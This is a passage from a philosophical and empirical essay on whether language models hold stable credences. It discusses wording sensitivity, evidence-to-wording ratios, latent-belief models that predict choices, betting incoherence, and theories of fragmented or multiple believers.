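In a long conversation, a model usually receives evidence along with arguments, opinions and its own earlier replies, and these other inputs can change its stated views a great deal. GPT-5's answers shifted substantially after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and questions about safety, and Grok 4's political answers shifted after it read texts from the opposing side. When the models later had to make choices between tools that implied an opinion, those choices tended to shift in line with their stated views.

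Not all of this should count as instability, because a text from the opposing side may contain good arguments, and a good argument is a reason to change one's mind. The agreement between statements and choices also suggests that more than the wording of the reports had changed. The main question is whether the arguments justified such a large change, and there is no agreed way to calculate that for moral and political questions.

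Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, use small artificial problems, such as finding the fault in a circuit. A program can work out exactly which answers remain possible after each message, so it can distinguish a justified change from a reaction to irrelevant text. This is a much cleaner test than one using political opinions, but it provides little evidence about beliefs that a model has from training.

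Probabilities can drift even when the context adds no information. In *From Drift to Coherence*, models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, and their probabilities shift at first and then settle. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, probabilities collected in separate conversations often broke basic rules, including the rule that equivalent descriptions of an event should receive equal probability. The stronger models were mostly coherent when they answered everything in one dialogue, where they could see their earlier answers. Seeing those answers may have made them more consistent, as memory does for people who repeat a judgment. Tests of rewording should therefore use a new conversation for each wording, so that consistency with earlier replies isn't mistaken for stability.

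### A ratio of evidence to wording

These results suggest comparing the two kinds of movement directly:

evidence-to-wording ratio = average movement towards the evidence / average gap between two equivalent wordings.

The numerator measures movement under evidence. We ask the question in the same words before and after giving the evidence, and count movement in the wrong direction as negative, because otherwise random noise would look like a response to the evidence. The denominator measures movement under wording, which is the average absolute difference between readings for pairs of wordings.

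The five river replies (0.70, 0.78, 0.66, 0.81 and 0.75) form ten pairs, with an average gap of 0.076. Suppose we now tell the model that an atlas lists the Danube as longer, and that the atlas is six times as likely to list it that way if it is longer as if it is not. The odds should rise from 2.85 to 17.1, and the credence from 0.74 to about 0.94. If the average reading moves by that amount, the ratio of this movement to the average gap is 0.20/0.076, or 2.6.

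Compressing the readings can bring them within any fixed limit on spread, but it can't improve this ratio. If we shrink every distance to a tenth of its size, the movements become 0.020 and 0.0076 and the ratio is still 2.6. The program that always prints 0.75 and the one that stores a random number for each pair of rivers both get 0/0, so neither earns a good score for being steady.

Suppose we take one reading before the evidence and one after, each with a randomly chosen wording, and wording effects are normally distributed with the same spread both times. The second reading will then be on the correct side of the first 79% of the time if the ratio is 1, 94% if it is 2, and 98% if it is 2.6.

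No ratio can serve as the minimum for having a credence, however, because the ratio depends on the evidence we choose. If the atlas were only 1.5 times as likely to favour the Danube when the Danube is longer as when it isn't, the credence should rise to 0.81 and the ratio would be 0.9. The model would have responded correctly in both cases. Exaggerated reactions also raise the ratio. A model that jumps to 0.99 after reading the better atlas scores 3.3, more than the model that responds correctly.

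We therefore need a standard for the numerator. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) gives one for a model's confidence in its own answers. When the evidence changes, confidence should change as much as the chance of success does. For a proposition such as the one about the rivers, the standard would be the change that Bayes' rule requires.

Expressing the wording effect as an amount of evidence also avoids depending on the choice of evidence. In log-odds, the river replies have a standard deviation of 0.32, so a typical wording effect multiplies the odds by about 1.4. Moving from the lowest reply to the highest multiplies them by 2.2, so changing the wording can have as much effect as evidence that is about twice as likely if the Danube is longer. These figures assume that the model reacts fully to evidence. If its log-odds move only half as far as they should, a typical wording effect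 is equivalent to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.9.

### The ratio in existing data

The coin experiments by Li and colleagues provide both terms for three small models. Each model estimated how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and I have divided those estimates by 100. The evidence term in the table is the difference between a model's estimate after seeing a list of 64 outcomes plus 16 new tosses with 75% heads, and its estimate after the same list plus 16 new tosses with 25% heads. The wording term is the average gap between the model's estimates across four ways of introducing the same list.

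| Model | Movement from evidence | Movement from wording | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.07 | 0.051 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 0.007 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.4 |
| Ideal observer | 0.098 | 0 | no upper limit |

The ratios are rough, since the movements from evidence are rounded to two decimals and the movements from wording are averages over lists of several lengths, but they still show how the ratio can mislead. Llama has the best ratio of the three models because wording moved it even less than evidence did, yet evidence moved it only about a fifth as far as the ideal observer. Qwen moved about 70% as far as it should have, which seems more important than Llama's steadiness for an estimate that is supposed to reflect the tosses. Any report of the ratio should therefore also give the movement from evidence as a share of the correct movement.

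Qwen's wording effect of 0.051 is large compared with the effect of evidence. An ideal observer who had seen 32 heads in 64 tosses would need to see seven or eight more heads in a row to move that far. Changing how the list was introduced affected Gemma's answer more than switching between two opposite sets of 16 tosses. It would therefore be hard to defend attributing to Gemma a credence based on those tosses, at least when it answers this question without reasoning.

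The SciQ results for GPT-3.5 allow a similar comparison, with an irrelevant passage instead of a new wording. The supporting passage moved average confidence by 0.092 and the irrelevant one by 0.137, a ratio of 0.7. In log-odds, the movements are 1.06 and 0.83, a ratio of 1.3. The supporting passage has the larger effect in log-odds because that scale accounts for how little room confidence has to rise from its starting point of 0.851. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results, and log-odds seem better when readings are close to 0 or 1.

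Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, measured both kinds of movement in one study. Dixon groups phrases by meaning, so that "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" count towards the same patient state. If one prompt gives these phrases probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and another gives 0.20 and 0.40, the total is 0.60 both times. Dixon then converts such totals into probabilities for the states, using a step calibrated on separate cases. With two language models, the results stayed largely stable under paraphrase and responded appropriately when Dixon altered the evidence, although the order of the evidence still mattered. These data could supply a ratio for each model, but part of the stability may come from the grouping and calibration, and Dixon accordingly does not claim to have found a model's "true belief".

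## Whether one hidden degree of belief predicts answers and choices

If a model has a credence about the Danube, that credence should affect the percentages the model states, the bets it accepts and the decisions it makes, so a number inferred from some of these outputs should help us predict the others. Smolin and Wilder tested this by treating each output as a noisy reflection of a degree of belief and asking whether one hidden number for each case is enough to predict the model's remaining answers.

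### Sixteen answers about each case

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model reads a patient's profile, listing facts such as age, hypertension and smoking, and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether a given player is one. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment and judges which of two groups gave the higher average answer.

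For each case, a model answered 16 prompts at a temperature of 1, and every prompt told it to reason before answering. One prompt asked for a numerical probability. Two asked for a judgment on an ordered scale, which was either "Very unlikely" to "Very likely" or five ranges of probability. The other 13 asked for a decision between two options, such as whether to screen the patient or whether to vote against the player. The study tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

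### From one number to sixteen answers

Let z be the hidden degree of belief that the event is true, for instance that the patient has kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder assume that the stated probability varies around z:

stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ).

This is a distribution between 0 and 1 with a mean of z and a standard deviation of √(z(1 − z)/(φ + 1)). The reports are steadier when φ is larger. With z = 0.74 and φ = 52, the standard deviation is 0.06, as in the river example.

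For each decision j, the formula is

log-odds of acting = α_j + β_j × (log-odds of z), with β_j > 0.

The slope β_j measures how sharply the choice depends on z. If it is large, the language model switches abruptly from not acting to acting as z passes a threshold, and if it is close to zero, z hardly affects the choice. The threshold is the value of z at which the language model is equally likely to act or not act, which is where the log-odds of z equal −α_j/β_j. The two ordered scales follow a similar formula with several thresholds. The statistical model assumes that the 16 answers are independent given z, so z has to account for all the ways they vary together from case to case.

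The slope has to be positive because a belief is supposed to guide action. Suppose acting gains g points if the event is true and loses l points if it is false. The expected gain is zg − (1 − z)l, which rises with z. An agent that wants points may choose carelessly, but it shouldn't become less likely to act as its probability of winning rises. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* proves a general version of this result for a broad class of nearly rational agents, without assuming anything specific about what they want.

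Without such a restriction, successful prediction would show very little. Thirteen decisions with two options each have 8,192 possible combinations, so a number with four decimal places could encode any one of them. That number would predict every choice perfectly even if it had nothing to do with how probable the event seemed.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the parameters on one set of cases and tested the predictions on about 100 other cases per domain. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgments.

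### How well the hidden number predicts

The predictions were scored by concordance and R². Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. R² is the share of the variance in the answers that the predictions account for. For highly capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 and R² about 60 to 90%. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. Those models' choices rose with z, but weakly and noisily, whereas the strongest models came close to switching at a fixed threshold.

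Adding a second hidden number for each case didn't noticeably improve the predictions, so one number captured what the 16 answers had in common about as well as two. More flexible curves didn't noticeably improve the predictions either.

In the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90% of the predictive performance, measured as concordance above 0.5. For example, if the other 15 answers together predicted a decision with a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability by itself would reach at least 0.86. Asking a strong model for a probability is therefore a good way to learn how a case ranks among others. In weak models, the stated probability is a much poorer guide to z, and z itself is less predictive.

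In their most impressive result, Smolin and Wilder estimated the link between z and choices in two domains and used it to predict choices in the third. For the strongest models, these predictions had concordances close to 1 and an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. A formula that captured only the models' tendency to screen elderly patients would not help predict choices in Werewolf, but one that describes how a model acts on a given degree of belief could.

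### One decision in three framings

Twelve of the 13 decisions belong to the matched sets described earlier, in which a probability threshold, a bet and a pair of error costs should all lead to the same choice. In the set whose threshold is one third, the bet gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not, so its expected value is

2z − (1 − z) = 3z − 1,

which is positive when z is above one third. When a missed case is twice as costly as a false alarm, not screening has an expected cost of 2z and screening an expected cost of 1 − z, and these are equal when z is one third. In general, a bet that pays r points, or a missed case that costs r times as much as a false alarm, gives a threshold of 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used r = 2, 4, 9 and 19, for thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

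With z = 0.40, a model should accept the bet and screen the patient when given the other two prompts. If it screens the patient but refuses the bet, it could still have a single z of 0.40 but apply different thresholds, say 0.33 for screening and 0.50 for betting. The formula allows this because each prompt has its own α and β. Weaker models often required a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though these may not be probabilities that the models compare with the stated threshold.

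A model's choices may also reflect its own priorities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, separately, for a decision to diagnose, not to diagnose or to defer. They then estimated what weights on false alarms, missed cases and deferrals would best explain the decisions. The models' decisions were fairly consistent with some set of weights, but all the models had trouble describing those weights or adopting different ones on request. A model told to count a missed case double may therefore keep weighing it as usual, and so make a choice that is wrong by the prompt's standard even if its credence is perfectly steady.

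### How much depends on the reasoning

Every prompt included an instruction to reason first, so a model reasoned anew for each of the 16 answers. To measure the effect of this, Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases from each domain and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times, then sampled five probability reports after each stretch of reasoning. As mentioned earlier, differences between these stretches of reasoning accounted for about half of the variance among the reports for a case.

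This is a share of the variance within a case, so it doesn't measure how large the variation was. If the 25 reports about a patient have a standard deviation of 0.06, an even split means reasoning and reporting each contribute a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the reports have a standard deviation of 0.20, each contributes about 0.14. The first would be compatible with a fairly precise credence, while the second would mean the model could come to quite different opinions about the same patient.

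In a second experiment, the two models gave all 16 answers after each of 20 stretches of reasoning per case. Answers from one stretch generally predicted other answers from the same stretch better than they predicted answers from another, sometimes by a wide margin. But prediction across stretches still worked to some extent. The models' opinions about a case therefore had a part that persisted from one conversation to the next and a part that developed along the way. (Whether to treat each conversation as a separate believer is a further question.)

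### High concordance with imprecise beliefs

A concordance of 0.95 is possible even if z is very coarse. Suppose that half of the patients are obviously at high risk and half are obviously at low risk, and that the model screens a random 95% of the first group and a random 5% of the second. Someone who knows only which group a patient belongs to can predict the model's choices with a concordance of 0.95 and an R² of 81%. These figures are as good as those for capable models, but they require only a belief that risk is "likely" or "unlikely".

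The real results probably reflect more than two grades of belief. The decisions had thresholds from 5% to 33.3%, and a model with only two grades couldn't follow all of them, but the strongest model came close. However, the published figures don't show how well z ranks patients who all have a risk of about 10%. This is another form of the reliability paradox, since differences between easy cases can hide a wide spread within each case.

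The earlier reliability formula gives an idea of how wide the spread can be. Suppose it is 0.15, two and a half times that of the river replies. If credences have a standard deviation of 0.30 across cases, someone who knew every z exactly could still predict the stated probabilities with an R² of 80%. With a standard deviation of only 0.08, the R² would fall to 22%. Calculating concordance only among cases with similar values of z would separate these possibilities.

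### Changing the task without rewording it

The 16 prompts ask different things, and each appears in only one wording, so the experiment doesn't measure spread across equivalent wordings. It could also miss some wording effects, because if a prompt's phrasing makes a model more cautious about every patient, the fitted α for that prompt adjusts to account for the effect, and the predictions remain just as good.

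The description of a case is also identical in all 16 prompts. The kidney profiles contain odd phrases, such as "Self-reported hypertension (htn) is No." If one of these raises a model's estimate of the risk, it may raise all 16 answers together. That would make the answers easier to predict from one another, even though the estimate behind them would depend on incidental wording. To detect this, researchers would have to infer z from one description of the patient and predict the model's choices when it is given a paraphrase.

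*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* comes somewhat closer to a rewording test. The models in the study estimated the probability of a medical condition for 200 cases in each of four diagnostic tasks, with five repetitions. They also answered a version of the prompt stating that they would be scored by squared error. This adds no information about the patient, so an honest estimate should stay the same.

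| Model | Standard deviation when repeating the original prompt | Root-mean-square difference between the two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Two independent answers that each vary by 0.10 will differ by about 0.14 on this measure even if the wording has no effect. Only Llama's difference is larger than that. For the other three models, announcing the scoring rule had no visible effect beyond ordinary variation between runs. That variation was about as large as the typical variation in people's repeated judgments.

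### Bets against a model's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reach a much less favourable conclusion in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, a revised version of *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that actions often didn't match the confidence the models had expressed elsewhere.

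In their first test, models gave their confidence in future events from the forecasting site Metaculus, then bet up to $100 on the same events at odds based on the site's forecasts. For a bettor with logarithmic utility, the best share of capital to bet on "yes" is

(c − m) / (1 − m),

where c is the bettor's credence and m the market's probability, provided that c is higher. If the market gave the Danube a probability of 0.60, a credence of 0.74 would justify betting $35. The lowest river reply, 0.66, would justify $15 and the highest, 0.81, would justify $52.50, so the size of a bet is very sensitive to small changes in confidence.

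Pal and colleagues therefore checked whether the models at least bet on the side that their confidence favoured. No model did so more than 79% of the time in any condition, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. Inability to calculate can't be the main reason, because GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly when the event was a fair coin toss.

Random noise can't explain the worst of these results either. Suppose the stated confidence and the bet both come from one credence, with independent errors that are equally likely to be too high or too low. Each will then fall on the same side of the market price as the credence at least half the time, so they should agree with each other at least half the time. If a model bets against its own forecast more than half the time, the cause must be systematic.

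The betting prompt may have given models a reason to change their estimates, because it included the market's probability, which is evidence about the event. A model that first gave 0.80 might reasonably move to 0.60 on learning that the market's probability was 0.45, and then bet less, but it still shouldn't bet on "no". However, the published prompt for logarithmic utility contains a single worked example, in which the correct bet is on "yes", and some models may have followed it. The coin-toss prompt had one example for each side.

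The other two tests depend less on exact numbers. In one, models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a search tool if unsure. In the other, a user told them their answer was wrong. A coherent model should search more often and defer to the user more readily when its confidence is low. Pal and colleagues sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated a rank correlation, where 1 means behaviour always changed in the right direction from one group to the next. The search correlations were mostly positive but moderate, with values near zero for some combinations of model and confidence reading. In the user test, when confidence was read from token probabilities, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.44. These scores are rather noisy, because each group in the search test contained only about 40 questions.

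Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and think both are probably partly right. The confidence readings may fail to capture the state that guides the model's actions, or the model may have no single fixed confidence that guides them all. Smolin and Wilder's results support the first explanation for newer models, since a shared state predicted those models' choices well. Their results don't refute the findings for GPT-4o, because Smolin and Wilder also found much less coherence in weaker models. The two studies also apply different standards. If a model consistently accepts bets only at better odds than it should require, its choices will differ from the best bets but may still be easy to predict from z.

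### Finding where the mismatch arises

A wrong decision can come from a bad estimate or from a failure to act on a good one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate the two by using artificial problems with a known correct probability:

total loss = loss from the reported belief + loss from not acting on it.

Suppose the correct probability of disease is 0.30, and a model loses two points for a missed case and one for a false alarm. Its expected loss is then 0.7 points if it screens and 0.6 if it doesn't. The model reports a probability of 0.40, which would justify screening, but decides not to screen. Acting on the reported probability would have raised its expected loss by 0.1 points. Because the model chose the better option, someone who looked only at the decision would find no avoidable loss and miss the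 mismatch. One possible explanation is that the model used a better estimate for its decision than the one it reported.

On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no errors in estimating the probability or choosing an action. On harder ones, the estimate was the main source of loss for such models. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 often chose badly even on simple problems. When Sun and colleagues gave it the probability and asked only for the decision, it chose the right action 87 to 90% of the time without reasoning, and reliably with medium reasoning. Some mismatches between confidence and action are therefore failures of calculation, which are weak evidence about whether the model has a credence.

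*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often gave useful estimates of their own confidence but made little use of them when deciding whether to answer. They kept answering questions when mistakes carried heavy penalties, although they would have earned more by declining whenever their stated confidence was too low.

### When choices contain more information than reports

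*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests whether a reported probability includes all the model's information that is relevant to its decision. If it does, among patients with the same reported probability, those the model diagnoses as ill should be no more likely to be ill than the others. All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test, though often by a small amount. Adding the model's decision to its reported probability reduced the error in predicting the condition by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

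Noise in the reports would produce this kind of failure even if the model's credences were perfectly steady. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.60 that each patient in one group is ill, and 0.20 for each patient in another. Both credences are accurate, and the model diagnoses illness only in the first group. Because its reports are noisy, it sometimes reports 0.40 for patients in either group. Among patients with that report, 60% of those it diagnoses as ill are ill, compared with 20% of the rest. The test correctly shows that 0.40 isn't the model's credence, but it doesn't show that the model has none.

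Smolin and Wilder ran a similar test with z in place of a single report. For highly capable models, the decisions held little information beyond z, less than 5% relative to how common the outcome was. This fits the idea that combining many outputs gets closer to the credence than one report does. The test was lenient, though, because they inferred z from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing.

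The models did better on the requirement that choices move in the right direction as the reported probability rises. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met it, one clearly violated it, and the other six were consistent with a weaker form. Meeting both requirements would still show only that a nearly rational agent with the reported beliefs could have made the same choices. A model that misreported its beliefs but acted as if its reports were true would also meet both requirements.

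### How much noise prediction allows

Interpretationists can treat results like Smolin and Wilder's as direct evidence of belief, because they think an attribution of belief is justified mainly by how well it predicts behaviour. Someone who thinks a credence must be a particular kind of internal state could accept all the results and still doubt that the models have one. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge this, and claim only that it is useful to describe capable models as having beliefs.

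If the standard is predictive success, the noise we can tolerate depends on which choices we want to predict. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.74 and follows the choice formula with the correct threshold. The river replies have a standard deviation of 0.32 in log-odds, and noise of that size in the model's choices corresponds to a slope β of about 5.7.

| Noise in log-odds | Slope β | Acts when the threshold is one third | Acts when the threshold is two thirds |
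|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32, as in the river replies | 5.7 | more than 99.9% | 88% |
| three times as much | 1.9 | 96% | 66% |
| ten times as much | 0.57 | 73% | 55% |

With three times the noise of the river replies, attributing a credence of 0.74 still lets us predict almost exactly what the model will do at a threshold of one third, but at two thirds the prediction is only modestly better than a coin toss. With ten times the noise, the attribution helps little at either threshold, and a rival description, such as "this model usually accepts bets", might well predict the model's choices equally well.

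Research on preferences shows that one number can predict choices very well but little else. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices held out from the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Judges preferred the texts written for highly ranked outcomes only 51% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to write better, since judges preferred their texts 77% of the time when the models were directly urged to make an effort.

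Predicting an order is also easier than getting the amounts to agree. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) compared models' estimates of how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, trading the second for the first should be worth $20 to them. The models' answers departed from such patterns enough to suggest that no single utility function can faithfully summarize them. The same could happen with credences, because a number that ranks patients correctly for many decisions can still be too inconsistent to support attributing a credence of 0.74 rather than 0.60.

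The transfer Smolin and Wilder found between domains and framings is better evidence than a good fit to one kind of choice, but all of their outputs are direct answers to questions about a single case. A credence should also influence what a model does when nobody asks for a judgment, such as whether it looks something up or how firmly it asserts a claim in the middle of an essay. Pal and colleagues' search test examined this sort of behaviour in older models, with moderate results. Smolin and Wilder leave to future work whether the belief they infer also predicts behaviour outside such one-off decisions.

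## What a wide spread could show other than the absence of a credence

A wide spread in readings of a model's confidence has at least five possible explanations. The model may have a precise credence that we measure badly, a credence that is itself a range, or different credences in different contexts. The answers may come from more than one believer, or the model may have no credence.

We can't tell from the size of the spread which explanation is right. Suppose two models each answer many equivalent versions of the river question. One model's readings form a single hump around 0.60, while the other's form two equal clusters near 0.45 and 0.75, each with a standard deviation of 0.03.

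| | Single hump | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Readings between 0.55 and 0.65 | 26% | less than 0.1% |
| Typical error if we predict the overall mean | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Typical error if we know the cluster and predict its mean | does not apply | 0.03 |

A credence of 0.60 summarizes the single hump fairly well, but the model with two clusters almost never gives an answer near 0.60. The shape of the distribution is therefore more informative than its width, but it isn't decisive. A single hump could come from noise around a precise credence, from arbitrary picks within a range, or from a program that draws random numbers from a bell curve. Two clusters could come from two contexts, two believers, or one credence reported on two scales.

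To choose between the explanations, we have to find out what the variation depends on and how the readings change when we ask further questions. We could tell the model about the atlas from the earlier example, which should multiply the odds by six.

| Explanation | Readings after new equivalent wordings | Readings after news of the atlas |
|---|---|---|
| One precise credence, measured badly | scattered around 0.60 again | scattered around 0.90 |
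| An imprecise credence from 0.45 to 0.75 | anywhere in that range, even after careful questioning | between 0.83 and 0.95 |
| Different credences in different contexts | near 0.45 or 0.75, depending on a recognisable context | near 0.83 or 0.95, depending on the context |
| Several believers | similar within one believer's answers, different between believers | higher for each believer, but still different between them |
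| No credence | unrelated to anything about rivers | no systematic change |

### A precise credence behind noisy reports

If one credence underlies all the reports, the confidence a model states under different wordings should rise and fall together from one question to the next. Xia and colleagues checked this for several models by correlating the confidence each stated after differently worded requests. The correlations were stronger in the larger models.

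*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) suggests where such a shared signal might be. In the model Gemma, activations at the line break just after an answer accounted for differences in stated confidence that token probabilities couldn't explain. Replacing these activations with their average, even at a single layer, disrupted the model's confidence report. The stated number therefore seems to depend partly on something the model has computed by the end of its answer. The case for a precise credence would be stronger if this signal stayed the same when the request for confidence was reworded.

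Bad measurement can also produce two clusters. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models give phrases such as "unlikely" higher probabilities than people do. Suppose, with invented values, that a model has a credence of 0.75 and reports it either as "0.75" or as "possible". The model uses "possible" for about 0.75, but people typically use it for about 0.45. If we convert the word using people's values, we get two clusters from one credence. We can detect this by testing other propositions. If the converted values are about 0.30 too low there as well, a conversion fitted to those propositions will merge the two river clusters.

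Ghosh and colleagues conclude from their comparison of formats that stated confidence "cannot be treated as a stable scalar property of the model". Someone who believes in a precise credence can accept this, because it concerns the reports and not the credence behind them. But their position is suspiciously easy to defend, since they can blame any disagreement on the measurement. The supposed true value may also depend on which wordings we choose. The mean is 0.60 if half of the wordings produce readings in the upper cluster, and 0.69 if four fifths do.

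The best reply is to commit to a value in advance. We estimate the credence and the size of the error from some of the wordings, then use these estimates to predict the model's bets, its response to the atlas and the readings for other wordings. The model with the single hump could pass this test, but the model with two clusters would fail it unless a conversion merged them.

### A credence that is itself a range

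A person's credence can be a range, such as 0.45 to 0.75, when her evidence leaves her opinion open within those limits. She has no hidden exact number in between. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that numbers can suggest more precision than a speaker has, and that vaguer words can be better for topics without precise probabilities. If a model's credence is also a range and it is asked for a single number, it has to pick one, and small differences in wording may influence the choice. That variation isn't an error, because no single number was correct.

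We could distinguish an imprecise credence from noise by asking the model for the lowest and highest probabilities it considers reasonable. A model with an imprecise credence should give roughly the same range, such as 0.45 to 0.75, however we word the question. A model with a precise credence and noisy reports would more likely give narrow ranges that vary with the wording, such as 0.55 to 0.65 for one version and 0.70 to 0.80 for another.

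Trying more wordings also helps show whether the readings follow a bell curve or are picks from a range with fixed limits. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 0.35 with five wordings and 0.67 with fifty. If they are picks from a range 0.30 wide, the gap should grow no larger than 0.30.

If this explanation treats whatever range the readings cover as the model's credence, no spread could count against attributing one. A model that answers anywhere between 0.05 and 0.95 would have a credence covering that range, and so would a random-number generator with the same limits.

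The range therefore has to yield predictions that could fail. A range estimated from one set of wordings should contain the readings for another set. A model with a credence from 0.45 to 0.75 should also refuse to buy a one-point ticket on the Danube for 0.80 or sell one for 0.40. After news of the atlas, both limits should rise. A range from 0.05 to 0.95 rules out so little that it would pass most such tests but be almost useless for predicting what the model will do.

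Independent evidence of how wide the range should be would also help. The stability scores of Dies and colleagues might provide it, since models' opinions tended to move further under challenge when the scores were low. If low scores also went with wide ranges under rewording, imprecision would be a more plausible explanation than noise in the reports. If the width of the range were unrelated to these scores or to how much evidence the model has, there would be little reason to call the range a credence.

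### Different credences in different contexts

Information can be available to someone for one purpose but not for another. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, give the example of Jack, who immediately knows where Beatrice Ogden lives if someone mentions her name, but can't name the person in apartment 23-H. They describe such a state of mind with an access table, which lists kinds of situation and the information available in each. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), each row of the table contains a whole credence function, and a person should choose the act with the highest expected utility according to the row for their situation.

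Another of their examples closely resembles the two clusters. A witness to a crime confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but confidently helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless face. If we say that she is very uncertain about the beard, we wrongly predict that she will hesitate. Describing her only as confused would not distinguish her from a witness who picked beardless men and described a bearded one.

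The average is misleading in the same way for the model with two clusters. Suppose a ticket pays one point if the claim about the Danube is true, and costs 0.60 points. A model with a credence of 0.60 should be indifferent between buying the ticket and refusing it, but a fragmented model should buy it in one context and refuse it in the other.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found something like this inside models. They trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers in Gemma 3 27B, then replayed conversations in which a chatbot discussed its own consciousness or came to describe itself as a god. The probe still separated the answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but its classifications reversed for questions related to the conversation,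 such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The model's opinions may have changed with the context, but Lampinen and colleagues warn that what a probe measures may also change during a conversation. These contexts also differ far more than two equivalent wordings of a question about rivers.

Fragmentation can accommodate any set of readings if we divide contexts finely enough, for instance by giving every wording its own row. Elga and Rayo acknowledge this problem, and want the rows to be fine enough to capture most of a person's rational dispositions but coarse enough to describe them systematically. We can test whether a proposed division is useful by applying it to new wordings. For the model with two clusters, two rows would cut the typical error from 0.15 to 0.03 if we can tell from a new wording which row applies. Dividing the single hump by a feature of the wording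 that makes no difference would leave the error at 0.15.

Someone might reply that the model has no credence until we ask, and forms a new one each time. Elga and Rayo consider a similar suggestion about Jack, and ask what in his earlier state of mind explains why one question brings the answer to mind so easily. If the explanation is a memory that only some questions bring back, we still need something like an access table to specify which questions those are. The same goes for a model that reliably gives 0.75 after some wordings and 0.45 after others.

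Reasoning could help distinguish fragmentation from an imprecise credence. Schwarz failed to notice that a chess move allowed an easy checkmate, and he writes that the problem was "one of access, not ignorance". Access can improve with thought. In Elga and Rayo's theory, each step of reasoning makes more logical information available in every row, so thinking tends to unify a fragmented mind. If the two clusters result from poor access, they should move closer together when the model reasons at length before answering. An imprecise credence should stay about as wide, unless the reasoning uncovers new considerations.

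Smolin and Wilder found that one hidden number predicted capable models' percentages, bets and decisions about as well as two did. If these drew on separate credences, two numbers should have predicted them better. But the models could still be fragmented across equivalent wordings, with a different credence for each.

### Several believers

A model may serve thousands of people at once, so its answers may not all belong to one believer. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. On this view, a new conversation is normally with a new entity, which has its own "quasi-beliefs".

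*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) considers three main candidates for the mind in a language model. It might be a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation. It might be only the part of a conversation in which the model keeps the same persona, meaning a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs and values. Or it might be the mechanisms behind a persona wherever that persona appears, in which case many conversations would share one believer.

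If each conversation has its own believer, equivalent questions should get similar answers within a conversation but may get different answers in different conversations. If the believer is a persona shared between conversations, answers should agree across conversations whenever the model has adopted that persona, and a single conversation could produce both clusters of answers if the persona changed halfway through. Researchers could copy a conversation after some reasoning and ask each copy the question in different words, so that the model can't repeat an earlier answer. Smolin and Wilder did something similar with repeated reports and found that the reports depended partly on the reasoning that preceded them.

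Beckmann and Butlin base their argument for treating a conversation as a unit on how models process text. A model stores information about each token and retrieves it later through attention. In Llama 3 70B, a prediction made after 100 earlier tokens draws on 64,000 such links to them (8 in each of 80 layers for every token). They think this answers Jonathan Birch, who holds that the lasting conversation partner is an illusion because little more than the transcript connects one step to the next. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) also argues against Birch that the characters models simulate could plausibly have minds.

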